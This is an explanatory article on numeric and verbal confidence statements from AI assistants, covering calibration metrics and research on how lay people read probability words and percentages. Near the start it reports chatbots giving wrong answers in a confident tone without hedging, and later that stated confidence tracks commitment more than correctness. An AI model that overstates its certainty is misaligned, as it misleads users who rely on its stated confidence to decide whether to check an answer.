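# Numeric confidence from AI assistants: what lay users understand and what can be audited

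## What does it mean for an assistant to be 80% confident?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes give wrong answers in fluent prose. Stated confidence is what an assistant tells the user, in words or numbers, about how likely its answer is to be right. It matters most to lay users (people without training in statistics or in the subject they're asking about) because they have few other ways to judge an answer. Psychologists have studied for decades how people read statements of likelihood, and weather forecasters have long worked on how to score them. Since about 2022, computer scientists have been testing whether language models (the systems that generate an assistant's text) can produce good ones.

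Suppose a user in Britain asks when an online tax return is due. An assistant could reply "31 January", "probably 31 January", or "31 January, and I'm 80% sure". All three replies give the same date, but the last two also help the user decide whether to check it.

Chatbots have often answered without hedging when they should have expressed doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 test by the Columbia Journalism Review in which chatbots had to identify news articles from a snippet. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the result shows that a confident tone can be a poor sign of accuracy. Saying "probably" is more candid but harder to check, because someone first has to decide what number the word stands for. *A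 Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking models directly for a number produced usable numbers more reliably than converting their hedging phrases did.

### What the 80% refers to

"80% sure" has at least three plausible readings. It could mean that this answer has an 80% chance of being right, that 80% of the text is right, or that 80% of the sources agree, as when four out of five websites give the date as 31 January.

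These readings can give very different figures. If a reply contains ten claims, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, then on average eight of them will be right, but the chance that the whole reply is right is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). Agreement among sources can also mislead, because four websites may have copied the same outdated page. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) found that lay users vary in how they read such figures.

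From here on, "80% sure" means this answer has an 80% chance of being right. This is the reading the user needs when deciding whether to act on the date, and the standard scoring methods assume it.

A percentage can also be ambiguous when the question concerns an event that hasn't happened yet. If a user asks whether it will rain tomorrow and the assistant replies "30%", the figure describes the weather and doesn't cover the possibility that the assistant used the forecast for the wrong town. A complete reply might need two percentages, such as "I'm 95% sure that the forecast is a 30% chance of rain." The tax deadline involves no such randomness because the authorities have already set the date, so the only uncertainty is whether the assistant has it right.

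Everyday English marks this difference. In *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016) distinguished epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in knowledge, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world. Whether the Amazon is longer than the Nile is an epistemic question, and whether a fair coin will land heads at least once in two flips is an aleatory one. In two years of New York Times articles, and in experiments where participants chose the more natural wording, people tended to use "sure" and "confident" for gaps in knowledge and "chance" and "likely" for random events. To listeners, "I'm 90% sure" suggested that the speaker was relying on a feeling of knowing, while "there's a 90% chance" suggested reasoning from how often such things happen. So "I'm 80% sure" is the natural wording for the tax date.

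A date is either right or wrong, so one answer can't show whether 80% was a good estimate. Ülkümen and colleagues note that people can treat their own knowledge as a matter of frequency, by asking how often they turn out to be right when they feel this sure. An assistant's confidence can be checked the same way. Of a hundred answers that came with "80% sure", about eighty should be right. The 80% describes this class of answers, even though the user sees only one. Weather forecasts confuse people for the same reason. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) point out in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* that a single-event probability doesn't specify the class of events it refers to, so people can interpret the same forecast in contradictory ways.

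### Ten answers, scored by hand

An assistant is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Discrimination is how consistently it gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the exact numbers.

The invented example below shows how researchers measure both. An assistant answers ten questions, five at 90% confidence and five at 60%, and gets seven right. The last column shows the results if the assistant had stated 70% confidence for each of the same ten answers.

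| Answer | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared difference | Squared difference at a constant 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 90% | right | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 90% | right | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 90% | right | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 90% | right | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 60% | right | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 60% | right | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 60% | wrong | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 60% | wrong | 0.36 | 0.49 |
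| 10 | 60% | wrong | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Total | | 7 right | 1.45 | 2.10 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The score goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), a proposal for judging weather forecasts. A right answer at 90% contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a wrong answer at 60% contributes (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. A wrong answer at 90% would have contributed 0.81. Here the squared differences total 1.45 over ten answers, so the Brier score is 0.145.

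The expected calibration error, or ECE, works on groups. Sort the answers by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (group size ÷ total) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In the 90% group all five answers were right, a gap of 0.10. In the 60% group two of five were right, which is 40%, a gap of 0.20. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. (Ten answers are far too few for a real verdict. An assistant whose 90% really means 90% will still get five out of five right 59% of the time.)

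With the constant 70%, all the answers fall into one group whose average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is zero, a perfect score. The varied numbers get a mediocre score but are more useful to the user. Someone who looks up the five answers marked 60% catches all three mistakes. When every answer is marked 70%, the user can't tell which ones to look up, and checking five at random catches one and a half mistakes on average.

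AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, picks this up. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. The varied numbers give the right answer higher confidence in 15 pairs and tie in 6, for a score of 18/21, or 0.86. The constant 70% ties in all 21 and scores 0.5, the same as a coin flip. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to report confidence, gives this as the reason to publish AUROC and the Brier score alongside the ECE.

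The Brier score is attractive because it responds to both properties. Lower is better, and the varied numbers score 0.145 against 0.21 for the constant 70%. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and compared them with a guesser that picks at random and reports 25%. That guesser is right a quarter of the time, so its expected score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The best two scored 0.103 and the worst 0.367. The guesser's 0.1875 also beats the constant 70%'s 0.21, although both are calibrated and the guesser gets far fewer answers right. This happens because a calibrated constant of *p* always scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is worst at 50%. Brier scores are therefore only comparable on the same set of questions.

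A confidence score can have a good AUROC even if it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a score that reflects only how hard each question is and ignores the answer. It had a perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a score could help a user see that tax questions are riskier than spelling questions, but it could not help them choose between 31 January and 31 October as the answer to the same tax question.

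### Where a model's number comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for one. The model generates "80%" as it generates any other text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This works with any assistant, even if its maker gives no access to the model's internals. However, the procedure doesn't guarantee that the figure reflects a calculation or anything else about the answer.

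Token probabilities are a second source of confidence scores. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and researchers can combine the probabilities of the tokens that make up the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean, which keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. If "31 January" consisted of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the score would be the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. These probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. When Kim and Kang held the answers fixed and changed only that text, the average score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

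The remaining source is agreement among repeated answers. If someone asks the model the tax question twenty times and sixteen replies give 31 January, the confidence is 80%. Replies have to be counted by meaning, since different wordings can express the same answer. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about whose servant a Shakespeare character is, where "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" should count as the same answer. Repeating the question takes more computing, and it can only show that a model is consistent, since a model that learned the wrong date may give it all twenty times. Researchers also combine the sources. For example, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) averages the stated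 numbers over the repeated answers that agree with the majority.

These numbers don't all seem to measure the same thing. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence, then decided in a separate step whether to give the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The stated ratings predicted that decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. In four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, the stated ratings predicted correctness with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities.

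### Faithfulness, and how the three properties come apart

A third property, faithfulness, is needed to address that gap. Faithfulness is how closely stated confidence matches other measures of the model's own uncertainty, such as how much its answers vary when the question is repeated. Unlike calibration, it does not depend on whether the answer is right.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measure how faithfully an answer's wording reflects the model's confidence in each claim. A second language model rates how decisive the wording is from 0 to 1, on a scale the researchers checked against human ratings. They estimate the model's confidence as the share of 20 further answers that support the claim. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average difference between the two numbers across claims. If a flat "31 January" rates 1.0 for decisiveness but only 12 of 20 further answers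 support it, the score is 1 − |1.0 − 0.6| = 0.6. If the wording were "probably 31 January" and rated 0.7, the score would be 0.9.

Whether an assistant's stated confidence counts as faithful depends on which measure of the model's uncertainty it is compared with, so any claim of faithfulness has to name the measure. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, applied three such measures to the same step-by-step reasoning. For one model, QwQ-32B, on a set of very hard expert questions, average confidence was 0.82 by a measure that uses the model's internal activations, 0.61 by token probabilities and 0.70 by repeated sampling. The model answered 11% of the questions correctly.

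Each of the three properties can hold without the others. Imagine three assistants that each get seven answers out of ten right:

- One attaches 70% to everything, while its repeated answers agree fully on some questions and scatter on others. It is calibrated, but it neither discriminates nor reflects its own uncertainty.
- One attaches 99% to its right answers and 95% to its wrong ones, though the wrong ones change each time the user asks again. It discriminates perfectly, but its numbers are far too high and don't match the scatter.
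- One gives the same answer every time and attaches 100% to it. It is entirely faithful, and its three wrong answers look exactly like its seven right ones.

The last of these is probably the most awkward for a lay user, because asking again won't expose the error. Faithfulness and accuracy-based measures are also only loosely related in real models. Across 16 models, Liu and colleagues compared faithfulness with the calibration error of the confidence they derived from repeated answers. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.58, so in some models more faithful results went with larger calibration errors.

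Developers publish rules on how their assistants should express uncertainty, but whether any of the replies about the tax return serves the person who asked depends on questions we can't answer by defining terms. What do people without statistical training understand by "probably" or "80% sure", and do they act on it sensibly? What can anyone check afterwards, given that the user sees one answer and calibration is measured over many? And what should the people who train and test assistants reward if they want honest confidence and not just a persuasive tone?

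## How do lay people read words such as "likely"?

An assistant that replies "probably 31 January" leaves the user to put a number on "probably". *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, doctors, science writers and others. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between studies. The paper also found that modifiers such as "very" roughly halve the distance to the end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" means about 85%.

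Averages are less useful to someone writing for one reader. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how lay people understand these words in health information. Across studies, the average reading of "rare" ranged from 7 to 21%, and that of "common" from 34 to 71%. Individual answers ranged from 0 to 80% for "rare" and from 10 to 100% for "common", so one patient may take "rare" to mean a higher risk than another takes "common" to mean.

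Lay readers also took the words on European drug labels to mean far higher probabilities than the official ones. Under the European Commission's guideline, a "rare" side effect has a probability of 0.01 to 0.1% and a "common" one a probability of 1 to 10%. On average, lay readers put "rare" at about 10% and "common" at about 59%.

### Differences between people, and between contexts

People disagree about what a word such as "likely" means, and the same person may read it differently in another sentence. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski reports on his online quiz, in which more than 5,000 people put percentages on phrases and chose which of two phrases meant the higher probability. Answers varied most for "realistic possibility", which British officials use for a 40–50% chance. Nationality and age explained very little of the variation.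 An American's estimate, for example, was typically only 1.03 times a Briton's, so adjusting an assistant's words to the user's country wouldn't help much. Some participants also contradicted themselves by giving the higher percentage to the phrase they had ranked as less probable.

Context can greatly change how people read these words, even among professionals. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025) compared avalanche forecasters with the people who use their forecasts in Scotland. When "likely" described triggering an avalanche, 10 of the 19 forecasters took it to mean 50% or less, and one of them put it at 8 slopes in 100. The users' answers ranged from below 10% to 100%, although their average was close to the forecasters'.

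The study's explanation for the low figures is that people seem to judge "likely" against the base rate, which is how often something normally happens. If avalanches are rare, a 10% chance of one is high, and a speaker may call it "likely" even if they might never say that about a 10% chance of rain. A user who doesn't know the base rate can't adjust for it, and lay users often ask an assistant about a subject because they don't know such things.

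Severity has a smaller effect in the health studies. Andreadis and colleagues found that people read "rare" as 10.1% on average for a severe event and 14.1% for a mild one, and "common" as 43.1% and 50.5%. Part of this difference may be the base-rate effect again, if readers assume that severe side effects occur less often. Severity can also change what speakers say. The review cites an experiment in which polite speakers conveyed lower risks than less polite ones, so a listener who thinks a doctor is being tactful may have reason to read "possibly" as a higher probability.

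### "Possible" and other words with two readings

"Possible" was the exception in Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) recounts that people's answers form two clusters, one near zero and one near 50%. Taken literally, the word only rules out impossibility, so it fits even a tiny probability. In conversation, it often suggests that the event has a real chance of happening. The average falls between the clusters and matches few people's answers.

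In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture on his research, the Norwegian psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen (2025) describes a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. He asked students to complete the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win …", and 80% wrote $1,000. They also wrote $1,000 when he changed "possible" to "almost impossible".

People may call an amount "likely" even when its probability is low. Teigen describes an experiment in which participants saw a chart of the possible costs of a highway, and 79% called a cost of $100–110 million likely, which had a 16% probability. Few called the high or low end of the chart likely, though each end also had a 16% probability. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *What is a "likely" amount?*, conclude that people use the word for the most typical value, however small its probability. An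 assistant could therefore call its best guess among many candidates "the likely answer" in ordinary English and still be wrong most of the time.

### Words that point up or down

Probability words also have what Teigen calls directionality. "A small chance" draws attention to the event happening, and "doubtful" draws attention to it not happening, even if the speaker has the same number in mind for both. In 1995, Teigen and his colleague Brun devised a test for this in which people continue a sentence with reasons. People tend to continue "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because …" with reasons for a rise, such as greater demand, and "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because …" with reasons against one. They agree much more about a word's direction than about its number.

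In an earlier experiment by Teigen, one forecaster said it was "possible" that the price of oil would reach $20, and another said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of participants thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told another group that the price had reached $20 and asked which forecaster had been more right. Two-thirds chose the one who had said "possible". So most of the second group gave more credit to the forecaster who most of the first group thought had the lower probability in mind.

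Directionality also affects decisions. In 1999, Teigen and Brun asked participants whether they would recommend a new migraine treatment to a patient. Nearly everyone recommended it when told there was "some possibility" it would help, but only about a third did when told this was "quite uncertain", though people took both phrases to mean a probability of roughly 30–35%. When the probability was given as a number, 58% recommended it. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) similarly found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers convey the probability more clearly.

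Teigen counts it as an advantage that words can suggest what to do, since decision makers often want advice. That is reasonable when a doctor who knows the patient chooses the phrase deliberately, but it is harder to defend for an assistant that may know little about what the user stands to lose. "It's possible that you've missed the deadline" and "it's doubtful that you've missed the deadline" could express the same estimate, yet only the first is likely to make the user check.

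Teigen reports that people trusted a plain statement, such as "Jack has two cars", more than the same statement with "it is certain that" in front. Mentioning certainty may suggest that somebody had doubts, or that Jack has at least two cars. An assistant's plain "31 January" may therefore sound surer than "it is certain that the date is 31 January".

### Does a published list of meanings help?

The usual remedy is a lexicon, a published list that assigns each probability word a range of numbers. Sherman Kent, who helped found the CIA's Office of National Estimates, proposed an early one for intelligence reports. The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* describes a survey in which even NATO officers familiar with Kent's scale didn't follow it when they interpreted probability words.

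Official lexicons also differ. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) compared American and British intelligence lexicons and found that the two assign different probability ranges to every phrase. They also examined the lexicon of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and used answers from over 300 Americans to work out which range best suited each phrase.

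| Phrase | US intelligence | UK Defence Intelligence | IPCC | Best fit for US survey participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very (or highly) unlikely | 5–20% | under 10% | under 10% | 0–15% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 15–20% | under 33% | 15–40% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–70% | over 66% | 40–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 75–85% | over 90% | 75–100% |

Under these lists, an American analyst would call a 30% chance "unlikely", while a British one would call it a "realistic possibility", which at the time covered 25–50%. "Unlikely" also draws attention to the chance that the event won't happen, while "realistic possibility" draws attention to the chance that it will.

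The IPCC's ranges matched lay readers' interpretations poorly. In a study by Ho and colleagues, 27% of British readers' best estimates and 25% of Australian readers' fell inside the official range for the word they had just read, even though the readers had access to the IPCC's table. Ranges based on American answers captured 41–50% of the same estimates. Part of that improvement comes from wider ranges at the ends of the scale, where "very likely" covers 25 percentage points instead of 10. Still, readers have less to unlearn when the ranges are based on ordinary usage.

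Printing the numeric range beside a word such as "likely" helps readers more than giving them a separate table. Budescu and colleagues tested this with sentences from IPCC reports, such as "It is very likely that hot extremes … will continue to become more frequent." In one study, readers' best estimates fell inside the official range 21% of the time with no guide, 19% with a separate table and 30% with the range printed in the sentence. In another, people clicked the link to the table only one time in eight.

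In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) ran a larger comparison using the US intelligence lexicon. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, and randomly assigned each to one of four formats. The first group saw only the words, the second could click through to the full table of ranges, the third could hover over a word to see its range, and the fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "likely (55–80%)". Everyone read the same eight statements from US intelligence reports and gave a minimum, a best and a maximum estimate of the probability the authors meant.

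The main score was the overlap between the reader's range and the official one, divided by the total span of the two. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the ranges overlapped by 10 points out of a total span of 19, for a score of 53%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this penalizes precise readers. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% has understood the official range of 55–80% but scores only 60%. They rescored the data using the share of the reader's range that lay inside the official one.

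| Format | Overlap, original score | Overlap, rescored | Best estimate inside official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The brackets group clearly did best on every measure. Only about half the people in the link and hover groups looked at the range at all. Even those who looked had less overlap on the original score (44% and 49%) than the brackets group, though they looked at the range for only some of the statements.

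Participants who saw the official range in brackets only needed to repeat it, so it may be surprising that 18% of their best estimates still fell outside it. The experiment measured what readers thought the authors meant and didn't test whether they made better decisions. Readers had the most trouble with "unlikely" in every format, and their answers for the two negative phrases were more spread out than those for "likely" and "very likely".

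Mandel and Irwin point out that the range in "likely (55–80%)" defines the word, but a reader could easily take it for the analyst's own estimate of the event. An analyst whose estimate was 75–85% would have no suitable label, since that range straddles "likely" and "very likely". They suggest that organisations could drop the words and give only the analyst's range. In their later experiment with 1,202 people and NATO's lexicon, ranges alone and ranges beside words both produced better agreement than words alone.

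A help page that defines "likely" would probably do little to help an assistant's users. Putting the number in the sentence works much better, and the word then mainly adds direction and tone. Words alone also lose distinctions that a forecaster could have made, and they make an answer harder to score later.

### Do speakers prefer words and listeners numbers?

People favour words when they state a probability and numbers when they receive one, which psychologists call the preference paradox. Erev and Cohen (1990) named it in *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*. In their study, three of four basketball experts almost always used words to predict events in upcoming games, and the fourth almost always used numbers. Twenty-one lay people who played the expert made 67% of their predictions in words.

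The paradox that people prefer to receive probabilities as numbers but give them in words is weaker than its name suggests. Juanchich and Sirota, in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, review a 1993 survey in which 70% of participants preferred to receive numbers, but only 45% usually preferred to give words. In another survey they cite, patients split almost evenly, with 35% preferring words and 32% numbers. The larger body of health research shows a clearer preference for numbers. Andreadis and colleagues found that most people preferred numbers, alone or with words, in 10 of 12 samples. When people could choose both, 18% to 54% did.

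Whether speakers express uncertainty in words or numbers also depends on what they are unsure about. In Juanchich and Sirota's first experiment, 55 people gave their opinions aloud. They used words 83% of the time for gaps in knowledge, such as whether a name belonged to a Norwegian fish, but 36% of the time for dice and cards. In a written version with about 200 people, the rates were 70% and 30%. In a third experiment, pie charts showed participants the exact probability for every question, and the rates were nearly equal, at 42% and 41%.

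This suggests that people use words largely because their sense of the probability is vague. Other research supports this, finding that most people picked a vague number, such as "a likelihood of 30–40%", over a word when both were offered. Fear of blame seems to explain less, since Erev and Cohen's experts used words no more often when listeners had money at stake in the predictions.

Uncertainty about the tax date comes from a gap in knowledge, so a human adviser would probably say "I think it's 31 January" without giving a percentage. Leaving out the number suits the speaker, but most listeners in these studies wanted one, so an assistant shouldn't necessarily do the same. It can give a rough number if an exact one would be misleading.

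### Do models use the words as people do?

Even if readers agreed on what "unlikely" means, an assistant could use it for a different probability. Petridis and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with 19 language models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model to rate 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", on a scale from 0 to 100, ten times per expression, and compared the averages with Mosteller and Youtz's figures for people.

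The models ranked the words in the same order as people did and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people, and also varied most between models. The models gave most of the other words somewhat higher numbers than people did. Taken at face value, these results suggest that a user who reads "side effects are unlikely" will tend to infer a lower risk than the model would attach to the phrase. The upward shift appeared about 2 points larger for negative words than for positive ones, but the evidence for that difference was weak.

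Some of the shift may arise because the human figures are old. In Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis, the averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96, close to the 100 that exact opposites would give. Wintle and colleagues' participants, asked about the words in isolation, averaged 75 for "likely" and 22 for "unlikely", a total of 97. On this pair, the models resemble a recent lay sample more than the old benchmark. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that human usage may have changed.

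Another test measured how consistently each model used these words. The model received a number and chose a word for it, then in a separate query turned that word back into a number. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25, and four of the smaller models did worse than that. A table translating words into numbers would be almost useless for those four, but the larger models use the words consistently enough for one to make sense.

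The findings above concern words presented without a topic. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues, who attached the words to statements and asked models what probability the speaker had in mind. Models gave the same word a higher probability when they rated the statement as true, and this effect was much larger than in people. If a user pastes in a doctor's letter and asks how worried the doctor sounds, whether the model rates the diagnosis as true may therefore affect how it interprets "unlikely".

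## Do lay people understand percentages better?

A percentage saves the reader from guessing what number "likely" stands for. Most of the evidence favours giving one, but a reader who understands the number "80%" can still misunderstand what it refers to, and the wording around it can change how they react.

Health risks are the best-studied numbers of this kind. Bonner, Trevena and colleagues (2021) review that research in *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* and conclude that patients understand a risk more accurately from numbers than from words, even though some prefer words because they seem easier. Numbers also let readers compare risks that a leaflet might describe with the same word, such as two "low" risks that affect 5 and 4 people in 1,000.

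Few experiments have directly tested whether lay people understand percentages better than words. The Making Numbers Meaningful project searched for every experiment up to 2020 that compared ways of presenting health numbers to the public. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reports the project's results on tasks such as recalling a probability, picking the larger of two or doing a calculation. Only 6 of the 218 findings compared numbers with words.

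### Decisions with weather forecasts

Understanding a number matters mainly if it leads to better decisions. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc describes a small body of research suggesting that non-experts can make good use of probabilities in weather forecasts, though much earlier work in psychology implied otherwise.

A probability can help someone decide whether a precaution is worthwhile. Suppose the manager of a road maintenance company has to decide each winter night whether to salt a road. Salting costs $1,000, and an icy, unsalted road brings a $6,000 penalty, so salting saves money on average when the chance of ice is above one in six, or about 17%. A manager who hears that the temperature will "probably stay above freezing" can't tell whether the chance of ice is 10% or 30%, and so can't tell whether to salt. Similarly, checking the tax deadline takes a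 minute and filing late costs £100, so even "95% sure" leaves enough doubt to justify a check.

### A 30% chance of what?

People can use a forecast without knowing exactly what it means. In 2002, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens about the forecast "There is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow." Participants chose between three meanings:

- it will rain in 30% of the region;
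- it will rain for 30% of the time;
- it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow.

Meteorologists mean the last of these, but people disagreed about what the 30% referred to. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' meaning, compared with only between a fifth and a third of people in the European cities. Europeans most often chose 30% of the time, and most often rejected the meteorologists' meaning as the worst of the three. Some people offered other readings, such as that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

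People seem to learn little from living with such forecasts. New York's media had carried rain probabilities since 1965 and the Dutch media since 1975, but people who had lived with the forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the standard meaning. The Dutch weather service's own website mixed up the probability of rain with the area it would cover, describing a 30–70% chance as both "possible" and "in some places". The confusion also persists in the United States. The journalist Sharon Begley, in *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy*, reports on a study of 450 college students led by the psychologist Susan Joslyn, who said that only about half of people know what the forecast means.

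In the five-city survey, how people interpreted the chance of rain made little practical difference. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked how high that chance had to be before people would take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer was 56% among those who chose the meteorologists' meaning, 54% among those who thought the percentage referred to time and 51% among those who thought it referred to region.

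Patients can misread a medical risk when a percentage is given without specifying who or what is being counted. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that the antidepressant Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. When he instead said that three to five of every ten patients he prescribed it to had such a problem, patients seemed less anxious.

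Percentages that describe a change can mislead in a similar way. Bodemer and Gaissmaier, in *Risk Communication in Health*, discuss a press release claiming that screening could cut deaths from prostate cancer by 20%. In the trial behind it, this meant one fewer such death for every 1,410 men screened. The 20% was a share of a small risk, and the press release left out the size of that risk.

An assistant can avoid much of this confusion by saying what the percentage refers to. "I'm 80% sure that 31 January is the right date" is less likely to be read as meaning that 80% of the reply is right, or that 80% of websites agree.

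### The same chance can seem larger or smaller

Even when people know what a number refers to, its format affects how large it seems. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), another part of the Making Numbers Meaningful review, provides the fullest evidence, covering 466 findings from 161 articles. The ratings in brackets below describe how credible and consistent the findings are, not how large the effect is, so "strong" can mean good evidence for a small difference.

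| Change in format | How likely the event seems | What people intend to do |
|---|---|---|
| "1 in 20" instead of "5%" or "5 in 100" | More likely (strong) | More inclined to act (moderate) |
| "5%" instead of "5 in 100" | No difference (strong) | Unclear |
| "90% survive" instead of "10% die" | Survival seems more likely (strong) | More willing to have the treatment (strong) |
| "10% get side effects" instead of "90% don't" | Side effects seem more likely (moderate) | Less willing to have the treatment (strong) |
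| "Rare" instead of the official number for it | More likely (strong) | Less willing to take the drug (strong) |
| Adding a story about someone who had the side effect | More likely (moderate) | Less willing to take the drug (moderate) |

People tend to see a chance as larger, or worry about it more, when it is written in a form like "1 in 20". This is known as the 1-in-X effect, and it appeared in 16 of 22 findings. Bonner and colleagues describe the effect as small but consistent, and they advise against using the format in material meant to be neutral. The format also makes chances harder to compare, because 1 in 50 is a bigger chance than 1 in 100 even though it contains the smaller number.

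The rows about survival and side effects show framing, which means describing the same facts by their good or bad side. In all 11 findings on good outcomes, people thought success was more likely when they read the chance of success than when they read the chance of failure. Results for bad outcomes were mixed, and four of the eight main findings showed no effect on how likely the outcome seemed.

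An assistant can also frame the same estimate as "I'm 80% sure the date is right" or "there's a 1 in 5 chance that the date is wrong." If the health findings carry over, the second wording would worry users more, because it is framed around the bad outcome and uses the 1-in-X format. An assistant that switched between the two could seem less sure of one answer than another when it was equally sure of both.

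There is much less evidence that any format changes what people do. Of the 466 findings, 67 concerned behaviour or intentions, and most of those relied on what people said they had done or would do. The review's abstract lists only the 1-in-X format, stories and framing as having moderate or strong evidence for these outcomes. Its tables also compare words with numbers, and words had the greater impact in 8 of 10 findings. Several of those 8 used the European labels for drug side effects, which lay readers take to mean far higher risks than the regulators intended. The words probably had more impact because readers overestimated the risk, so these findings are not a good reason to prefer words.

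### People who find numbers difficult

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers. Bonner and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 19% of adults in 23 countries are at or below the lowest numeracy level, where people can count, sort and do basic arithmetic but not much more. An assistant with millions of users will have many users in this group.

Less numerate people tend to overestimate risks. Framing, their mood and the labels beside a number also influence them more. They are more prone to denominator neglect, focusing on how many people something happens to and paying too little attention to how many there are in total. For example, 20 in 1,000 can feel like a bigger risk than 3 in 100, although it is smaller. The 1-in-X effect, however, appears to be no more common among less numerate people.

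Confidence with numbers matters separately from skill. According to Bonner and colleagues, people who doubt their ability with numbers understand numerical information less well and make worse choices. Skill improves decisions mainly among people who also feel able to use numbers. Some users may therefore skip a percentage they could have understood.

It is hard to say how large these differences are because Ancker and colleagues didn't split their findings by numeracy. Too few studies were comparable, and researchers had measured numeracy in too many ways. The lack of a split may also explain why reviewers disagree about frequencies such as "20 in 100". Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that a chance seems no larger as a frequency than as a percentage, while Bonner and colleagues cite experiments in which it seemed larger, especially to less numerate people. They could both be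 right if the effect disappears when results are averaged over all readers.

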